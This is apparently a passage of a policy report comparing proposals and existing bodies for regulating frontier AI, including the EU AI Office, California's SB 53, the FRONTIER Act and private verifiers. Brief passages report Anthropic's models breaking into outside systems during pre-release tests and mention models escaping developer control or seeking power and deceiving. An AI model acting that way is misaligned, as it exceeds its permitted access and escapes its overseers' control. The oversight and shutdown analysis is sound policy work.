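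The ARC-AGI-3 comparison also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a higher score doesn't necessarily make a rule obsolete. A requirement to isolate test networks, for example, would have been as useful in November as in March. An AI agency could require developers to use the best available tests and update its list of tests through guidance, much as the alkali inspectors did with equipment. AISI moved from The Last Ones to a much harder range within eight months, partly because its tests were not legal rules.

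Guidance isn't binding, so the agency would still need to enforce the general duty through decisions about individual companies. Those companies might reasonably complain that they couldn't tell in advance what would satisfy the duty.

The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device, so that the maker doesn't need a new review for each one. This is useful when the maker knows what will change, but it would help much less with a new frontier model whose abilities surprise its developer. Rost notes that, as of early 2025, the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI.

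Wheeler's Brookings commentary suggests instead that industry experts and agency staff write codes of conduct together and that the agency enforce them. This might be faster, but it would give companies a large part in writing their own rules. An agency might also keep up by setting broad duties in its rules and putting the details in guidance, since ordinary rulemaking for every test and threshold would be too slow. No regulator has yet tried this with frontier models.

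### Models from other countries

A national agency can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a year-long review could keep an American model off the market while a similar foreign one became freely available. But AISI cautions against using this finding to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

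A delay of a few months could still be useful if defenders used the time to fix weaknesses. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Governments could also restrict the advanced chips that developers need. Hatz describes proposals modelled on uranium controls. One advantage of these proposals is that only a few companies supply the most advanced chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little once a model's weights are public. National approval is therefore most useful when the dangerous model is well ahead of its foreign rivals, and reviews need to be short.

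### Large companies and small ones

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, as some historians argue meat inspection did. Critics of SB 1047 feared the bill would do the same. According to Lindsey, more than 140 start-ups signed an open letter against it from the start-up investor Y Combinator. Critics also worried that the threat of liability would stop developers from sharing their models.

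The $100 million condition was partly an answer to this, since few start-ups could spend that much on training. But it exempted their models no matter how dangerous those models became. A government could instead cover all models with dangerous abilities and pay for small companies' tests. SB 1047 also included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. Public money wouldn't prevent capture, but it would remove one reason to exempt small developers' dangerous models.

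### Licences and free speech

An American agency would also have to deal with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, but the case ended before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to build models, but probably not the models' weights.

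If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law would normally need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court. The government would also have to justify any refusal. This last requirement could undo the main advantage of drug-style approval, which is that the maker bears the burden of proof. An AI agency might have to bear that burden itself, much as drug regulators did under the 1906 Act.

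Mark and Scher still think licensing would probably survive a court challenge. Courts are more lenient towards rules that don't depend on what speech is about, and many safety tests concern a model's conduct, such as attempts to gain power or deceive people. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon plainly concerns the content of its answers, so it would face a much stricter standard.

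The government could meet that standard in some cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Rules about security and isolated test networks should be easier to defend than a refusal to let someone publish, because they don't prevent speech. Even so, the law is uncertain enough that Congress shouldn't rely on licensing alone.

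### Which features carry over

| Feature | Does it suit advanced AI? |
|---|---|
| Specialist staff and inspections | Yes. AISI can measure some dangerous abilities, and inspectors could check security and isolation |
| Accident reporting and investigation | Yes, if developers must report serious incidents during testing as well as after release |
| Specialisation by industry | With changes. A new agency would cover frontier developers and leave most uses to existing agencies |
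| Flexible rules | With changes. Broad duties would stay in the rules, while guidance would set the tests |
| Approval before sale | With changes. Supervision would have to begin before release, and reviews would have to be short |
| Fixed numerical thresholds in a statute | No. Falling costs can make them obsolete within a few years |
| Withdrawal of a dangerous product | No, once people have downloaded the weights |
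| Proof of safety from tests alone | No, at least for now |

The last of these is the most serious problem for anyone who wants an FDA for AI. Drug trials, though imperfect, often let a regulator estimate how a drug will affect similar patients. The equivalent for AI would be tests that give a representative picture of how a system behaves in use, and Anthropic calls building them an open research problem. Until somebody solves it, an agency that demanded strong proof of good behaviour might have to refuse every frontier model. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would have to depend much more on containment, monitoring and the power to order a shutdown.

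## How AI regulators and proposals compare with the agency model

If tests can't show that a model is safe, a regulator needs a way to stop one that turns out to be dangerous. By December 2026 the European Union had given its AI regulator that power. Britain and the US government had testing bodies that depend on developers' cooperation, and several American states had passed laws based mainly on disclosure. Members of Congress and one AI company had drafted bills that would let the federal government halt a model. The drafts differ on who should make that decision and how much evidence it should require.

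### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so the Commission chooses the Office's head and can replace them. The Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

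The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new statute. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

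The Office can take these steps against a developer:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must give access, which can include the source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
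4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses any of these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

The Office can make a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can require a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", which gives it wide discretion, subject to review by the EU's courts.

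In the EU, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, but it does not need approval, or even a reply, before releasing the model. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that contains many of the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. This is close to the mix of broad duties and detailed guidance that might help a regulator keep up, but the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for only four months.

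In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal kept the powers over general-purpose models and would have given the Office more products to supervise.

### Testing bodies in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute created it, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. It tests models with developers' consent and can't make rules, demand documents or fine anyone. The Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill.

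The British institute therefore has less power than even the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel witnesses to give evidence and expect a reply to its recommendations. A developer can legally ignore the institute's findings.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

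### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The governor can dismiss the head of the emergency office but not the attorney general, whom voters elect.

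SB 53 sets no minimum standard for developers' plans, so a developer with a weak plan can comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan. No state official can use the law to stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but comes closer to creating an agency. It sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and will publish yearly reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

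California may soon go much further. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set minimum safety standards. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), developers would need independent testing during training as well as at release, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

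These recommendations are not yet a bill, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California could have a stronger AI regulator than the federal government does.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Like SB 53, the draft would make these developers publish plans for catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable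 and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would turn the leading state rules on outside audits into a national requirement. The Commerce Secretary could set minimum quality standards, and courts could issue injunctions against developers that broke the rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also establish CAISI in statute and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that CAISI would receive $300 million under the draft. That would pay for many more expert staff, but CAISI would still mainly evaluate models.

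### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version of the draft as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill protects neither from dismissal. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't have stopped the president from dismissing an official with these powers anyway.

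The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
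| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety plan is good enough |

The reports on internal use are an important addition, because Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests before release.

Most violations could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year for a single continuing violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, about four times as much. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the American penalties, which avoids the problem the Securities and Exchange Commission had in *Jarkesy* when it imposed a fine itself. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could also sue. Most of them are elected and none works for the president, so they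 would give the system some of the independence that its federal officials lack.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue the main rules through notice and comment, an ambitious deadline by the standards of US rulemaking. A very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. Even if the rules arrived on time, compulsory verification might begin 18 months or more after the bill became law, and developers could keep releasing models in the meantime.

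The bill also has a threshold problem similar to SB 1047's. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold and the limits on revenue and spending, but could not lower any of them. Yet the bill tells the Under Secretary to take falling costs into account, which are a reason to lower a threshold. If cheaper models trained with less computing became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new statute to cover them.

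FRONTIER also omits the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft, as the critical essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Members of the public, including employees, could still send confidential incident reports to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect employees whose employer found out and dismissed them. This could matter a great deal, since Boeing employees knew about the worrying simulator test on the 737 MAX and apparently did not tell the regulator.

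### How the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

FRONTIER would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. To use it, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

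1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. This lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding.
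4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge can overturn it if it is unlawful, arbitrary or capricious. Meanwhile the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

A model could therefore stay switched off for about six weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence, although the developer could raise constitutional objections sooner. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

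An order could cover a model's training, internal use and release, as well as any modified versions of the model. That goes further than the power to keep a drug off the market. But the government would have to find the danger and justify the order, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would leave the government with no other legal route if the procedure was too narrow.

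LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The harm it describes is about as severe as in FRONTIER, but a judge would decide whether to stop the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court to get an order. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public.

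Drug regulators had to work in a similar way under the 1906 Act. Anthropic's version gives developers much better protection from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Its disadvantage is that the AI model could stay in use while the judge considered technical evidence. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

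Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. But the department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so it would lack the power to revise rules, which has often made agencies useful.

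Hashim thinks the draft is much too weak but still prefers it to FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Anthropic called the draft's proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

Three other House members published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would introduce compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. It would also give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such a danger could be easier to show than a risk of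 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, depending on how the final text defines it. The announcement does not name the body that would enforce the law.

### Which state laws would survive

The biggest political dispute over these bills is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the three states' frontier laws would survive. But Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office that called those laws "federalized", and DLA Piper also thought the draft could preempt them.

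FRONTIER's preemption is narrower and has no end date. States could not impose new duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier draft.

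FRONTIER would probably override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with the independent testing that California now wants to require. California's proposed shutdown power might survive because it doesn't clearly fall under any of the three subjects. Anthropic's draft would block that power by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a national minimum that states could exceed.

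Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks don't stop at state lines. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because states have often acted when Congress has not. Both arguments have some force, but preemption is much easier to justify if the federal regulator can update its rules, which FRONTIER would allow and Anthropic's draft would not.

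### The powers compared

None of the laws in force requires a regulator to approve a model before release, nor would FRONTIER or Anthropic's draft. A dash in the table marks a point that the sponsors' announcement or the press reports do not cover.

| | Can it make rules? | How does it get information? | What must it show to stop a model? | Largest penalty | Who can remove its head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
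| EU AI Office | Partly, through the Commission | Demands documents and evaluates models | That withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement | It has no such power | None | Its department |
| US CAISI | No | By agreement | It has no such power | None | Commerce Department |
| California, SB 53 | Hardly any | Published plans and incident reports | It has no such power | $1 million per violation | Governor, for the emergency office |
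| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Published plans and incident reports | It has no such power | $3 million for a repeat violation | The governor appoints the department's head |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, minimum standards | Incident reports and audits | A violation, to get an injunction | $1 million a day | President, for the Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Incident reports, audits and licensed verifiers | Imminent catastrophic risk, in the Secretary's own finding | $10 million a day for violating an emergency order | Commerce Secretary, for the Under Secretary |
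| SAFE AI Act outline | – | Incident reports and outside checks | "A serious and immediate danger" | Civil penalties, amount not given | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Not for evaluators or model safety | Reports from registered evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved to a judge | – | President, for the Commerce Secretary |

The EU has the regulator most like a traditional agency. FRONTIER would create something fairly close to one, but private firms would provide most of the technical judgement.

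### Private verifiers

The idea of using such firms comes largely from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they proposed that governments create a market for regulation itself:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those results.
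3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

With private regulators, the government needs fewer experts of its own because it only has to judge results. Private regulators can also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change their tests without going through rulemaking. These advantages matter because public bodies in this field struggle with both staffing and speed.

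FRONTIER follows much of this plan. Its goal for developers is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Prospective verifiers would propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods are good enough for a licence. Verifiers would get access to a developer's records, staff and systems. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the developer at the same time.

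The main objection is that a company will choose the verifier that causes it the least trouble. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same incentive to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the problem is serious but that better rules can reduce it. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they normally chose and paid themselves. In a study of 473 factories, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response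 of Polluting Firms* (2013), they reported that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories in that group also cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

FRONTIER has some of these protections. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check their findings. But very large developers would still choose their own verifiers. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest could limit this choice, though the bill does not require the government to assign verifiers or pay them from a common fund.

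Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than checking a judgement about catastrophic risk. FRONTIER would take away a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, but a bad verifier could go a long time without a disaster. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% for the careful verifier and still 95% for the lax one. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers mainly by their methods, which takes the expert staff that the system was meant to spare it from hiring.

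The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms might be willing to do the work without this protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little more than its licence and reputation.

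Even so, these verifiers would be more independent than the Boeing employees who approve aircraft designs for the Federal Aviation Administration, because they would not work for the company they were checking. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing and so has an interest in more of it, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

### A new agency, an existing one or neither

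Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that it has taught governments a lot without delaying any releases. Opponents reply that developers can stop cooperating whenever they like. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The British institute's work shows that voluntary access can produce good information, but it doesn't show what would happen if a test result threatened a valuable release.

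Most of the federal bills would use an existing department. Commerce already has CAISI and its testing agreements, so it could start sooner than a new body. But Commerce also promotes American business, and FRONTIER would give the Commerce Secretary the job of switching off one of the country's most valuable products. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

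A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would avoid this by giving the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have defence, intelligence and health agencies, the national laboratories and the government's standards institute together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear sites. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. This plan makes good use of knowledge the government already has about weapons and disease, but with so many agencies involved, it could be hard to tell who was responsible if the safeguards failed.

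A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A new department could make safety its main job and would be clearly accountable for it. But it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and the AI companies, and might take years to become effective. It also would not be independent of the White House, since the president can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at any time.
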